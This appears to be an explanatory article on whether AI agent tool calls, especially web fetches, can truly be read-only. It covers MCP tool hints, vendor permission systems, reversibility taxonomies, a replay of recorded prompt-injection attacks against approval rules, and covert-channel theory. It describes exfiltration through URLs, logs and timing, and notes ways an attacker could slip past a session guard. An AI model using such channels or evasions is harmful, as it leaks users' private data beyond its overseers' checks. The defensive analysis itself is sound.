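# Can Any Agent Action Be Classified as Side-Effect Free?

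## What "read-only" and "side-effect free" mean

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to carry out tasks by taking actions. The model can only produce text, so it writes a request, known as a tool call, for other software to run a function such as reading a file, querying a database or fetching a web page. The software runs the function and returns the result. Many systems sort tool calls in advance. They usually run a call immediately if it is labelled "read-only", meaning that it retrieves information without changing the state it works on, but wait for a person's approval before deleting a file or sending a message.

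A side effect is any change a call makes beyond returning its answer. The idea seems clear for a search through local files, but less so once a call leaves the machine. A web server logs the pages it serves, a cache stores a copy, somebody pays for the traffic, and the agent may act differently because of what it read. Most of these changes don't matter, but some can send a user's private data to a stranger. Programmers, writers of web standards and agent builders count different changes as side effects, often while using the same terms.

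### Why systems sort the calls

Anthropic's documentation page *How the agent loop works* describes the cycle an agent follows. The model receives the user's request and a list of tools, then replies with text, tool calls or both. The software runs any tool calls and returns the results, which the model uses to choose its next step. The cycle ends when the model replies without calling a tool. To fix some failing tests, for instance, the agent runs them, gets three failures, opens two files, edits one and runs the tests again. A larger job can involve dozens of calls, and there is no limit on the number of rounds or the money spent unless the developer sets one.

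People who have to approve dozens of file reads by hand stop looking at them, so harmless calls run without a prompt. OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) argues against rigid lists of approved websites partly because frequent false alarms can train users to click through. Under Anthropic's *Configure permissions*, Claude Code, the company's coding agent, needs no approval to read and search files, but it does need approval to edit files or run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). The exception is a built-in list of shell commands that Claude Code treats as read-only and runs without a prompt in every mode. In "auto" mode, a classifier answers most of the remaining prompts for the user.

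Labelling tools read-only also lets an agent work faster. Anthropic's software can run read-only tools in parallel, but it runs tools that change state one at a time so that their edits do not collide. Developers can make a custom tool run in parallel by marking it read-only. OpenHands, another maker of agent software, also suggests running read-only operations in parallel, and warns of unexpected behaviour when tools share state.

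Whether an agent can safely retry a failed action depends on a related property, idempotence, which means that doing the action twice has the same intended effect as doing it once. Model Context Protocol (2026), the project behind a common standard for connecting tools to agents, provides machine-readable annotations for read-only and idempotent tools, so that software can skip the confirmation for a read-only tool and safely retry an idempotent one.

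Each of these privileges depends on a different condition. Skipping approval is fine if the user would not have objected, and running calls in parallel is fine if they do not interfere with each other. Retrying a call is fine if the second run changes nothing further, a condition that even destructive actions can meet. Deleting a file twice, for example, leaves the same state as deleting it once.

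### Four meanings

The strictest term, "pure", comes from programming. A pure function's result depends only on its arguments, and the function changes nothing else. Adding two numbers is pure, but reading a file is not, even if nothing on the disk changes, because the result depends on what the file contains. A read-only call is therefore almost never pure, though writers on agents use the word loosely. *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do* (Kovalenko and Redchych, 2026) trains small models in a simulated office, tests them in a simulated shop, and classifies every tool as pure, read, write or destructive. It defines pure tools as those that compute from their arguments alone, yet it includes the tool that returns the current date, which gives different answers to identical calls made before and after midnight. This hardly matters in a short simulated session, but it shows how easy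 it is to overlook a hidden input.

On the web, the usual word is "safe". HTTP, the protocol browsers and agents use to request pages, has several kinds of request, called methods; GET is the one that fetches a page. *HTTP Semantics* (Fielding, 2022), the standard also known as RFC 9110, defines safe methods in section 9.2.1 as those whose meaning is "essentially read-only". The client neither requests nor expects any change of state on the server, and reasonable use should cause no harm, loss of property or unusual burden. The server may still do more than the client asked. For example, it may write a log entry, which could fill the log and crash the server, or charge an advertiser when someone clicks an advertisement. The standard still counts these requests as safe because the client did not ask for the extra behaviour and "cannot be held accountable for it".

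That rule assigns responsibility for effects but does not establish that there are none. The older HTTP/1.0 standard, which survives online in Connected's *Safe Methods*, already conceded that nobody can ensure a server generates no side effects on a GET. If an address containing "do=delete" deletes something, Fielding requires the page's owner to disable that action for GET requests. *Safe interactions*, from the web standards consortium W3C, also makes the owner responsible: agents incur no obligations by retrieving a page, so it is wrong to publish a link that charges the credit card of whoever follows it. Fielding gives the purpose of this arrangement as letting search engines crawl the web without fear of causing harm.

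The rule fits AI agents less well. It excuses the client for side effects that the server adds, and a crawler adds nothing itself because it only follows addresses it finds. An agent can compose an address, and may do so with a user's private data in its working memory. Anything it writes in the address is part of what the client requested. Fielding warns elsewhere in the standard that addresses built from user-provided information can expose sensitive data, but a GET request to such an address still counts as safe, because "safe" has never meant that a request sends no data. IETF's *The HTTP QUERY Method* (2025), a draft for a new safe method, goes further by letting the request carry content in its body as well.

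A third meaning is that someone can reverse the change afterwards. Kovalenko and Redchych use reversibility to separate their write tools, whose changes a user can correct later, from destructive ones, whose changes nobody can undo. They classify tools by their consequences, so sending an email counts as destructive because other people have read it, even though the mailbox has only gained a message. The same reasoning applies to more actions than their table marks as destructive, because nobody can take back what a stranger has learned. They file product searches under "read", which is right inside a simulation with no outsiders watching, but on a real shop's website the shop learns from the same search what somebody is looking for.

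The last meaning is that the action reveals nothing to any observer, not even that it took place. An observer is any party who can see some trace of the call, such as a web server, a network operator or another user of a cache. None of the other three meanings requires this. Even a pure function does not meet the requirement if it runs on somebody else's computer, where the operator can read its arguments.

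### One web fetch, step by step

Suppose a user asks an agent when a museum opens, and the agent fetches one page from the museum's site without submitting a form or logging in.

The fetching software first asks a DNS resolver, a server that looks up the numerical address for the site's name. Whoever runs the resolver can then see that someone wants this site. *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of what websites can infer about an agent's user, names resolvers, internet providers and VPN providers as infrastructure with a privileged view of the traffic. If the agent's vendor fetches the site from its own machines, these operators see the vendor and not the user. The resolver may also store the result. According to *Fetch, Read, Reuse* (Chen, Canini and colleagues, 2026), it can store even a failed lookup and use it to answer later queries.

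Next the request reaches the museum's server, which typically logs it. The log entry can hold the full address, including the query string, the part after the question mark that sends data to the server. Normally that data is a date or a search term. If it is the user's email address, the fetch is exfiltration, meaning that private data has reached a party who should not have it. OpenAI notes that the user may never notice, since the request can run in the background. *Silent Egress* (2026) adds that checking the agent's visible answers misses these leaks altogether, because they travel in the tool calls. Request headers can also identify the requesting software and the page the link came from, as described in the relevant part of RFC 9110, in the copy that Varnish hosts.

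A single call can produce several log entries. Chen and colleagues put test pages on their own servers, asked commercial AI services about them between September and November 2026, and matched each answer to the requests in their logs. OpenAI's and Anthropic's fetchers sent a median of one page request per question, and xAI's sent six. Anthropic's also fetched the site's robots.txt, a file of rules for automated visitors. After a server error, OpenAI's fetcher made three to eight requests in all. When the researchers served an endless chain of redirects, xAI's followed 57 to 77 of them. With that many requests, the standard's clause about unusual burden seems relevant, at least for a small site.

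Reading a page can also affect other customers through caching. In every completed trial through their APIs, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI kept the fetched page and used it to answer other customers' questions, so the first customer's read determined what later customers got. When Chen and colleagues changed a page, OpenAI's service began giving updated answers after about 30 minutes, while Anthropic's and xAI's could stay out of date for a day or more. After a page returned an error on the first visit and the researchers repaired it, Anthropic's service kept reporting it as broken for as long as they tested, up to about 11 hours. If the museum's site is down when the agent calls, the service may keep telling other customers that the page is broken after the site is back up.

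Fetching a page also costs money. Vendors charge by the token, a piece of text that the model reads, and a failed fetch of a small page used about as many tokens as a successful one. Some fetches are expensive. A 2-megabyte page used about 760,000 tokens with Anthropic's basic fetch tool. With a newer version that filters pages by running code, one call on a 128-kilobyte page used about 2 million tokens and cost about $4. If the developer has set a spending cap, a fetch like that can use up the budget for the agent's remaining calls. A publisher that charges per fetch is paid once for a copy that may serve many readers.

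The fetch also takes time, which delays anything waiting for it. A site that receives several requests from one agent can record which pages were requested, in what order, and how far apart in time.

Finally, the page's text enters the agent's context, the material the model uses to choose its next step. This gives the museum, or anyone else who can write on its page, some influence over later calls. A prompt injection is text in retrieved material that the agent follows as if it were an instruction. Model Context Protocol states that language models cannot reliably tell a user's instructions from those an attacker has planted in a web page, an email or a calendar event. It concludes that risk belongs to the session, meaning one run of an agent with everything it has read and every tool it can call. Whether an email search tool is safe depends on what else the agent can do. The web fetch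 is awkward because it both brings in strangers' text and sends out web addresses.

The table applies the four meanings to each change.

| What the fetch changes | Pure | Safe (RFC 9110) | Reversible | Reveals nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name lookup | Broken | Holds | Partly: the stored result expires, the operator's knowledge does not | Broken |
| Server log | Broken | Holds | Broken: the agent cannot delete the entry | Broken |
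| Shared caches | Broken | Holds | Partly: copies expire, answers already given stay given | Broken: other users can get an older page |
| Quota or bill | Broken | Holds, short of an unusual burden | Broken, unless somebody refunds it | Broken toward the vendor |
| Elapsed time | Holds, by convention | Holds | Broken | Broken toward anyone who can time the requests |
| The agent's context | Holds: this is the answer itself | Holds | Partly: the user can discard the session, but not what the agent did in it | Holds until the next call |

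A fetch can have nearly all the effects in the table and still be "safe", because that definition concerns what the client asked for. Returning an answer, in the bottom row, is not a side effect under any of the four definitions, but it may be the most consequential thing the fetch does in a session with other tools.

### Which state, which observer

An agent can also leak information without writing it into an address. NIST's *covert channel*, a glossary entry from the US standards institute, defines the term as an unintended or unauthorised channel by which two cooperating parties pass information against a system's security policy, in a way that "does not exceed the entities' access authorizations". That last condition is a problem for permission systems because every step is allowed. In the variety defined in NIST's *covert storage channel*, one party writes to a place that another later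 reads, such as a server log. An agent that opens one of eight innocuous pages can signal up to three bits (log₂ 8 = 3) to whoever reads the log. The NIST definition assumes willing partners inside one system, so it only loosely fits an agent following instructions planted by a stranger. A side channel, which needs no sender, is an unintended trace, such as the timing or size of network packets, from which an observer can infer private information.

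Whether a call has side effects depends on which state is meant and who is observing it. Rose remarked in a 2017 message to the working group that maintains HTTP that "state-changing side effects" could easily be construed to include logs. Fields differ in how they specify the state and the observer. Security theorists fix the observer and require that nothing visible to that observer changes, a property they call noninterference. Alignment researchers choose a measure of the world's state and subtract an impact penalty from the agent's reward when the agent changes it. The museum fetch has no effect on the user's files as seen by the user, or on the museum's pages as seen by their visitors, but it does affect the museum's log as seen by whoever administers the site.

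## Surveys of the labels put on agent tools

Somebody has to decide whether a tool counts as read-only, and software relies on that decision every time an agent calls the tool. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) provides the closest thing to a standard set of labels. Developers download its main software kits nearly half a billion times a month, according to Model Context Protocol (2026). In MCP, a server is a program that offers tools, and a client is the software that runs the agent and calls them. Researchers have also proposed schemes for sorting agents' actions, most of which put a web fetch in or next to their most harmless class. When two researchers replayed recorded attacks against one scheme, whether it flagged 11 of 29 harmful actions depended on how the scheme treated web reading.

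### The four hints of the Model Context Protocol

In the Model Context Protocol, a server's author can attach four yes-or-no hints to each tool. The table lists each hint's definition and default from the protocol's schema, the formal description of its messages, along with uses that the project's maintainers suggested in March 2026.

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Possible use by a client |
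|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only | The tool does not modify its environment | False | Skip the confirmation prompt |
| Destructive | The tool may make destructive changes; if false, it only adds things | True | Show a warning first |
| Idempotent | Repeating a call with the same arguments has no further effect on the environment | False | Retry after a failure |
| Open-world | The tool may interact with an open-ended set of outside parties | True | Check the output for untrusted content |

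The defaults assume that a tool with no annotations might modify or destroy things, have further effects if called again, and interact with outside systems. But annotations are optional, and many servers omit them. The Model Context Protocol maintainers report that clients also vary in how strictly they apply the defaults.

The destructive and idempotent hints apply only to tools that are not read-only. Among tools marked read-only, only the open-world hint distinguishes a search through local files from a web fetch. The schema gives web search as an example of an open-world tool and memory as an example of a closed one. The maintainers explain the open-world hint in terms of where a tool reaches and what its output might bring back. No hint describes what data a call's arguments send out, although the maintainers suggest that a client could block open-world tools once a session has read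 private data. An accurately labelled web fetch is both read-only and open-world, so a client that checks only the read-only hint will run it without prompting the user.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a page of the current specification, requires clients to distrust a tool's annotations, including all four hints, unless they come from a trusted server. The server's author writes the annotations, so an untrusted server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. When the project reviewed the original proposal, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of the protocol's creators, asked how a client could use an untrusted flag. Another reviewer, Basil Hosmer, argued that clients should ignore every annotation from an untrusted server, even the tool's display name. The project compromised by calling every annotation a hint and letting each client decide how much weight to give it.

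The read-only hint is mainly used to skip a confirmation, which makes sense only if the client relies on the hint. But the maintainers say most clients treat any installed server as trusted and draw no further distinctions. Even if the server's author is honest and marks a web fetch tool read-only, the agent can still send out private data by putting it in the address.

### What the maintainers claim for them

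Confirmation prompts are the most common use of annotations today. The maintainers also see a role for them in policy engines, programs that check each call against a set of rules. An imperfect hint can still be useful there because the engine compares it with other signals. Much of what they describe does not exist yet. No client lets users filter tools by annotation, and none shows the annotations in its approval prompts. The closest product is GitHub's read-only mode, which about 17% of users turn on. Developers of autonomous agents see confirmations as a hindrance and prefer sandboxes, which isolate the agent from the rest of the machine, while large companies want more annotations than the protocol has.

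The maintainers say that annotations enforce nothing and do not help a model resist prompt injection. They recommend network controls or a sandbox for anyone who needs a guarantee that a tool cannot exfiltrate data. They also say that one tool's annotations cannot capture the risk of a whole session. To describe that risk, they use the programmer Simon Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent that can fetch web pages and read a user's email has all three.

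Showing the labels to the model may not help much either. Kovalenko and Redchych added effect labels to the tool descriptions for their small models. This only slightly changed how often the models asked for confirmation on tools that were not in their training.

The hints have not changed since. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), which covers the revision of 28 July, lists nine major and twelve minor changes, none to the annotations. An interest group with facilitators from GitHub and OpenAI has been working on the subject since April. By then there were six proposals for changing the annotations. The group can only make recommendations about them. Its open questions include whether annotations should be able to change from one call to the next and whether a tool's responses should carry them too. Both matter for a web fetch, whose risk depends on the address and the content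 returned.

The July revision made tool calls easier for network intermediaries to see. Requests over HTTP must now name the tool in a header, so that a company's gateway can route or meter them without reading the body. A server can also ask clients to copy chosen arguments into headers. The specification warns developers not to do this with passwords or personal data, because intermediaries can see header values. It also advises clients to show users a tool's inputs before calling the server, to avoid "malicious or accidental data exfiltration", and makes no exception for read-only tools. A client that skips the prompt for read-only tools loses a natural opportunity to show their inputs.

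### What vendors mean by "read-only"

In Anthropic's security documentation for Claude Code, the built-in list of read-only shell commands excludes those that fetch web content. In Manual mode, where the user answers the prompts, these commands need the user's approval before they run. Most other tools that make network requests need approval too. The same fetch can therefore be read-only under MCP's definition but not under Anthropic's.

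Anthropic also limits what the agent receives from the web. For most pages, Claude Code's fetching tool uses a separate model call to read the page and gives the agent only that call's answer. This reduces the agent's exposure to untrusted text, but the tool has already sent the URL by then. Anthropic checks the MCP servers in its directory against listing criteria but does not audit their security, so a listing does not establish that a server's hints are accurate.

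### Where published taxonomies put a web fetch

Researchers classify agents' actions for different purposes, and their classes depend on those purposes. Kovalenko and Redchych want small models to act safely and waste fewer calls. None of their tools fetches a web page, but a tool that did would fall in their "read" class. Their rule for this class is not to repeat a read without a write in between, which saves calls but doesn't affect who sees the request.

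Zhai, Li and Wang (2026), in *Revisable by Design*, do name web fetches. They want users to be able to change their minds while an agent is working, so they ask what it would cost to undo each step. They divide the agent's state in two. Its epistemic state, E, is what it has read and concluded, which software can always roll back by cutting the context short. The world state, W, is what it has changed outside. They then sort actions into four classes:

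- An idempotent action leaves W unchanged. Their examples are reading a file, querying a database and fetching a web page.
- A reversible action has an exact inverse, as creating a file does.
- A compensable action has no exact inverse, but a further action can make the result acceptable.
- An irreversible action has no remedy, or only a prohibitively expensive one.

Undoing an idempotent action takes no effort in this scheme. A task's "reversibility ratio" is the share of its tools that are idempotent or reversible, so an agent that can only fetch pages and read files scores the maximum of 1.

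Their formula for the idempotent class, exec(*a*) ∘ exec(*a*) ≡ exec(*a*), is the usual definition of idempotence, but it does not quite match their description in words. Deleting a file satisfies the formula and still changes W, while a web fetch fails it if W includes the server's log, since a second fetch adds a second entry. MCP's usage is almost the opposite, because its idempotent hint has a meaning only for tools that change something. These differences don't affect a user revising a travel plan, who has no need to undo a page view, but they would matter if a developer used the class to decide which calls can skip approval.

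*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard way for banks and their regulators to describe what an agent may do. It sorts actions into twelve classes by reversibility and consequence, from "read / retrieve" up to "delegate / spawn", which covers creating further agents. Reads are marked "n/a" for reversibility, and a footnote sets aside data leakage and theft through cyber vulnerabilities as out of scope. Each profile covers part of the risk separately by recording how sensitive the agent's data is, which Hsu and colleagues say can materially raise the risk of a read-only deployment.

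The exception is the system that Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built and tested in *Cordon*, which holds back an agent's actions until the whole task has passed a check. It separates local changes, which it can roll back, from effects that make information or behaviour visible outside. It counts network requests, like messages, among these effects. A fetch is harder to hold back than an email, because the agent usually needs the page before it can continue. For shell commands, the prototype blocks network access by default. If a tool declares that it needs the network, the prototype sends its traffic through a proxy with a list of allowed hosts.

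*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) presents the newest scheme, which has five classes of reversibility, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). A fetch starts in R0, but an optional rule can move it to R4 depending on what the agent has already read. The table compares all six schemes and includes an email for contrast.

| Scheme | Purpose | A web fetch | Sending an email |
|---|---|---|---|
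| Model Context Protocol | Deciding when to ask the user | Read-only and open-world, by definition | Not read-only; open-world |
| Kovalenko and Redchych | Training small models to use tools | Read, by definition | Destructive |
| Zhai and colleagues | Letting users revise a task midway | Idempotent, by name | Compensable: send a correction |
| Hsu and colleagues | Describing agents in finance | Class 1 of 12, by definition | Class 7 of 12: hard to reverse |
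| Cordon | Checking a whole task before its effects go out | Externally visible effect | Externally visible effect |
| Waghmare and Sufi | Deciding when to ask, by what can be undone | R0; R4 under the session rule | R4 |

The schemes vary more in how they classify the email than in how they classify the fetch. They all count the fact that an email reaches somebody, but they differ on how much a correction can repair. A fetch gives the website's owner information only as a by-product, and most of the schemes don't count by-products. Waghmare and Sufi make this explicit in their rule, which classes deliberate delivery of content to outsiders as R4 even if someone can delete the message. When an action merely happens to notify people, its class depends on whether the change itself is recoverable. Because the schemes share this omission, their agreement is weak evidence that a fetch is harmless.

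### A registry of 536 tools

Waghmare and Sufi, of Two Much Labs in Singapore, published their study on 17 November 2026. They compiled a registry of 536 tools from 20 MCP servers and gave each a draft class, using AI to help draft and audit the labels.

| Class | Criterion | Suggested policy | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | No change to external state within a declared boundary | Act without asking | 333 (62.1%) |
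| R1, restorable | The old state is on record, the agent can write it back, and no outsider has seen the change | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | A known further action gives an acceptable result at a limited cost | Ask, or use a budget approved in advance | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | Ask each time | 39 (7.3%) |
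| R4, irreversible | Disclosure, permanent destruction or another effect that nobody can recall or compensate | Never act without authorisation | 115 (21.5%) |

The 62.1% figure counts draft judgements, and it depends on the phrase "within a declared boundary". An edit cannot be R1 if an outsider has seen it, because nobody can undo what the outsider knows. R0 has no such condition, so a web fetch that reveals the user's interests to a stranger can be in a safer class than a shared-file edit that a stranger has seen.

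The authors compared their labels with the tools' own MCP hints, which they could verify for 481 of the tools. They first translated the hints into classes. Read-only tools became R0. Among the rest, open-world tools became R4, destructive closed-world tools became R3, and non-destructive closed-world tools became R1. The translated hints differed from the registry for 118 tools (24.5%). They were stricter in 85 cases and more lenient in 33.

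Much of this disagreement comes from the translation. In 81 of the 118 cases, the hints translated into R4 because the tool was open-world and not marked read-only, while the registry gave it a milder label. No combination of hints translates into R2 ("compensable"), so all 13 comparable tools that the registry put in R2 had to differ, and 11 of them are among those 81. The two sources matched on 280 of the 292 tools marked read-only in the hints, which the registry put in R0. Both sources leave out the same by-products, so this match is weaker evidence than it seems that the tools have no side effects.

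Ten tools have read-only hints but an R4 label in the registry, and these are the ones to worry about if the registry is right. Some may be harmless in ordinary use, because the registry labels each tool by the broadest thing it can do. If a client asked for approval before using any tool labelled R2 or higher, switching from the registry to the hints would change its decision for 61 tools. It would stop asking about 20 and start asking about 41.

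The study's check on its own labels was weak, as the authors acknowledge. Sufi, one of the two authors, reviewed a sample of 150 tools. He rated the first nine individually, then approved an AI system's proposed ratings in batches, and left two tools unrated for lack of evidence. Of the 148 ratings, 75 matched the registry, 67 were higher and six were lower. The 51% match rate is partly due to the sample, which included every R1 and R2 tool. Weighting each class by its share of the registry raises the match rate to about 74%.

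The disagreements were mostly in the middle classes. Sufi kept 28 of 34 tools in R0 and 30 of 34 in R4, but kept only one of 31 in R1 and moved the other 30 to higher classes. Ratings differed partly over who might be watching and who could carry out the recovery. The AI system also made mistakes, such as proposing R0 for a tool that searches a web page because it overlooked an option to write the output to a file.

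### Replaying recorded attacks

The study applied different approval rules to 2,158 recorded agent runs. Of these, 1,046 came from AgentDojo, a test of prompt injection in simulated settings such as a bank and a Slack workspace. The other 1,112 came from tau-squared-bench, which simulates customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. The agent in every run was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025. Across both sets, 1,209 runs were benign and 949 contained an injected attack.

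The attack succeeded in 47 runs. In 29 of them, the researchers could identify the action responsible because it contained the attacker's destination or because there was only one candidate. They checked which rules would have required the user's approval for that action.

The simplest serious rule requires approval before every write and never before a read. The authors compared it with a "session guard". Once a session has read data, the guard raises to R4 any call that could send data out, unless every destination is on an approved list. That list was empty in the replay.

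| Rule | Attack actions flagged, of 29 | Approval requests in 1,209 benign runs |
|---|---|---|
| Ask only about high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Ask about writes, not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Put every web visit in R4 | 29 | 1,911 |

The session guard flagged all 29 actions, and the read/write rule flagged 18. The guard flagged more because it counts reading a web page as a way for data to leave. Treating web visits as ordinary reads reduced its count to 18. All 11 additional actions were in the Slack tasks, where the guard flagged 14 of 14 and the read/write rule flagged three.

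The guard added nine approval requests across 1,209 benign runs, an increase of 0.47%, but that average is misleading because the effect varied by task. The two rules produced identical counts in all 1,112 customer-service runs. In the 21 benign Slack runs, the guard raised the number of requests from 34 to 47, with increases in nine of those runs. Requests fell by four in the office tasks. Results for an agent that mostly reads web pages would probably be closer to those for the Slack runs. The authors had expected the guard to reduce the number of requests, and they report that it did not.

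Nobody has shown that the guard would have stopped these attacks. The replay counts how often it would have prompted the user, but the rest of the recording plays on unchanged. A real user might have approved the harmful action, and a real agent might have tried something else after a refusal. The authors also had to assign classes to 106 benchmark tools themselves, because those tools were not in their registry. The 29 runs leave out 18 successful attacks in which the authors could not tell which action was responsible.

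They also simulated backing up files before changing them. Of 59 recorded additions to files, 15 met the conditions for treating a private, backed-up edit as R1, and all 15 files could be restored exactly. Treating these edits as R1 removed 15 approval requests, 14 of them in runs under attack. The rule still flagged all 29 attack actions.

### Testing whether "undo" works

Some of the registry's labels depend on a claim that somebody can undo the action, and the authors tested several of these claims. Their classifier passed all 738 checks of its rules, but they had derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the result shows only that the software works as designed.

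The experiments on real effects are more informative. An agent edited a file, and then a saved copy was restored. Restoring the copy worked in all four versions of the test when nobody had changed the file since the agent's edit, but otherwise it erased other people's later edits. A method that merges changes kept those edits if they were in a different paragraph from the agent's. If they were on the same line, it left the file unchanged and deferred to a person.

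The authors also ran 16 scenarios with six tools for Git, which tracks versions of code, and the database SQLite. Git's commit tool had an R1 label because a standard command reverses a commit. The reversal worked for an ordinary commit, but during a merge of two lines of work it lost the markers recording the unfinished merge. Deleting a newly created database table restored the original state in the simplest case, but if someone had since added a row, the deletion destroyed it.

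The effect of closing a browser tab depended on the browser and the page. When the authors reopened the tab, Chromium and Firefox recovered unsaved text from a plain text box, but Safari did not. None of the three recovered unsaved text from a rich-text editor. The registry has one label for closing a tab, R3, but no single label could fit all these cases.

Two of the six tools had R0 labels, one that shows pending changes in Git and one that queries SQLite. Neither changed the measured state, which included the contents of files and tables but not Git's internal timestamps or anything an outside observer could see. "No effect" was correct within those limits.

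### What a comparison of labels can establish

Comparing labels is a good way to find disagreements and missing categories. For example, MCP's hints cannot express "compensable", and a careful reviewer has trouble with "restorable". Kovalenko and Redchych cite a much larger census of 98,291 registered tools by Trofimov and Novikov, who found that MCP's hints are widely used but too coarse to describe what a call does where the agent interacts with the outside world.

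Surveying labels is less useful for learning what a tool will do in a particular call, because each label covers all of a tool's calls. The page-search tool that can write a file is one example, and database queries are another. Waghmare and Sufi warn that a query beginning with SELECT, the usual keyword for reading, may still change something because it can call functions that do. What a tool can do also depends on its deployment. Hsu and colleagues describe a conflict in which a bank's policy calls for read-only access while the agent's credential permits writing. They propose recording the conflict first and then testing what the agent can do in its own environment.

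An attacker makes the problem worse by influencing the arguments and choosing which tools to combine. Even the replay provides little evidence of this effect, because the people who wrote its attacks had no session guard to get around. An attacker who knew about the guard could look for a destination on the approved list, or for a tool that nobody had classified as able to send data out.

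## What security theory says about actions without effects

Tool labels describe what a tool does in ordinary use. Since the 1970s, security researchers have studied a harder case, in which a program tries to leak data through any trace it can leave. They defined exactly when an action has no effect on a given observer, and even reading a local file can fail that definition. They also developed a way to measure how much information a small effect can leak.

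### The confinement problem

*A Note on the Confinement Problem* (Lampson, 1973) describes a customer who runs someone else's program, called the service, on private data. The operating system can stop the service from opening files the customer has not granted. But the service needs some of the customer's data to do its job, and it may pass that data to its owner. Confining the service means preventing it from transmitting information to anyone but its caller. Lampson pointed out that a leak, unlike a wrong answer, usually leaves the customer no evidence. An agent that has followed a prompt injection is in much the same position as the service, since it legitimately holds user data that a stranger wants.

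Some of the leaks Lampson describes are obvious, such as the service writing to a file that its owner can read. Less obviously, the service can encode data in its bill, because the owner gets a copy, or vary how heavily it uses the machine so that another program can detect the slowdown. The example closest to a read-only tool call involves systems that block writing to a file while another program is reading it. On such a system, the service can leak data just by opening files to read them. The owner's program tries to open the same file for writing, and treats a refusal as a 1 and a success as a 0. Lampson used three files, one to carry the bit and two to synchronize the programs.

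Lampson sorted these leaks into three kinds. Storage channels use anything the service can write and an outsider can later read. Legitimate channels, such as the bill, exist to carry some information but can carry more. Covert channels, such as the load on the machine, were not meant for communication. Later writers use "covert" for storage channels too. A web fetch has all three kinds. The address is a legitimate channel, because a request has to send the server some information. A shared cache is a storage channel, and the pace of the requests is a covert channel.

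Total isolation, in which a program can call no other program, would solve the problem, but Lampson called it "quite impractical". A weaker rule lets a confined program call other programs if they are trusted or also confined. A web fetch breaks that rule unless the user trusts the server, because the user can't confine a server that someone else runs.

For legitimate and covert channels, Lampson proposed masking, in which the caller decides everything the program puts into them. A customer can mask the bill by working out the price in advance from published rates. Masking a fetch would mean that the user, or software the user trusts, chose the address and the moment of the request without influence from the agent. Masking can take a lot of resources, so Lampson also proposed limiting how much the channel can carry, which takes fewer but requires the customer to accept some leakage.

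### Finding the channels

Lampson doubted that anyone would find a rigorous way to identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Ten years later, in *Shared Resource Matrix Methodology* (1983), Kemmerer at least made the search systematic. The method covers both storage channels and timing channels. In a timing channel, the sender changes how long something takes and the receiver measures the delay with a clock. In *A Guide to Understanding Covert Channel Analysis of Trusted Systems* (1993), a handbook from the US National Computer Security Center, Gligor keeps the distinction for consistency with earlier standards but sees no fundamental difference between the two types in theory.

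The method starts with a table in which each row is an attribute of something that several programs share and each column is an operation they can perform. The analyst writes R where an operation refers to the attribute and M where the operation may modify it. An attribute whose row contains only one of the two letters cannot carry a message. These two rows are adapted from Kemmerer's example, a small system for reading and writing files.

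| Attribute | Write | Read | Lock for writing | Open for reading | Close | Ask whether open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File's contents | M | R | | | | |
| List of current readers | | R | R | R, M | R, M | R |

Only a write changes a file's contents (the first row), but reading has an effect too. A program must open a file before reading it, and opening it adds the program to the list of current readers. Another program cannot lock the file for writing until that list is empty. A program that may read but not write can therefore send a bit to one that may write but not read, and it can send more bits by using more files. This is essentially Lampson's file-opening leak, and the table makes it easy to see.

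A row with both letters is only a candidate covert channel. The analyst must check that the sender and receiver are different parties with no permitted way to communicate, that the sender can force the change, that the receiver can detect it, and that the two can synchronize. Kemmerer admitted that finding a workable scenario takes imagination.

Some references are indirect. Suppose that logging in consults the password file and updates a list of active users. An operation that reads the list may then reveal something about the passwords, so the analyst adds an R for the password file in that operation's column and repeats this until there is nothing left to add. By the same reasoning, an agent's tool that reads from a cache also reveals something about whatever determined the cache's contents.

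To cover timing channels, Kemmerer added a clock and an operation that lets a program give up the processor early. Two programs take turns, and one encodes a message in the length of its turn. If switching takes a millisecond and the programs can measure microseconds, this carries at most 998 bits per second at one bit per turn, and 6,369 at eight bits per turn. At sixteen bits the rate drops to 243, because some turns become very long. UT Austin's lecture slides *Detecting Covert Channels*, however, limit the method to storage channels. Kemmerer's table did flag the shared processor, but only after someone had thought to include the clock.

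The result depends on which rows the analyst includes. The table in the Texas slides covers a file's existence, size and security level but not its current readers, so it could not reveal the leak above. Gligor compared a table based on an operating system's reference manuals with an automated analysis of the source code. The manual-based table omitted about half the relevant operations for one of three internal variables and a third for another. A yes-or-no tool annotation contains much less detail than a reference manual.

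Kemmerer's method also worked on a real design for a secure network front end, where it revealed several channels. The worst could carry 5,000 bits per second under ideal conditions, and a typical one could carry 20. The designers then blocked or slowed the channels.

### Noninterference

*Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) gives a criterion for having no effect at all. One user does not interfere with a second if, for every possible history of all users' actions, deleting the first user's actions and running the rest again leaves what the second user sees unchanged.

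Millen (1987), in *Covert Channel Capacity*, states the definition in symbols. Let X and Y be users and let w be a sequence of inputs to the machine. Y(w) is what Y observes after that sequence, and w/X is the same sequence with X's inputs removed. X is noninterfering with Y if, for every w,

Y(w) = Y(w/X).

The definition applies to one observer at a time, so an action can interfere with Y but not with Z. It also covers delayed effects, because Y may observe the system at any later time.

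Goguen and Meseguer later proved a theorem that removes the need to check infinitely many histories one by one. As Gligor explains it, two states of the machine are equivalent for Y if Y could never tell them apart, whatever anybody does next. X is noninterfering with Y exactly when each of X's inputs leaves the machine in a state equivalent, for Y, to the one before. A proof can therefore check each operation separately. X's action may still change a great deal inside the machine, as long as Y can never detect it.

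Suppose the only thing Alice's agent can do is read a file containing the words "opens at nine". Bob uses the same machine.

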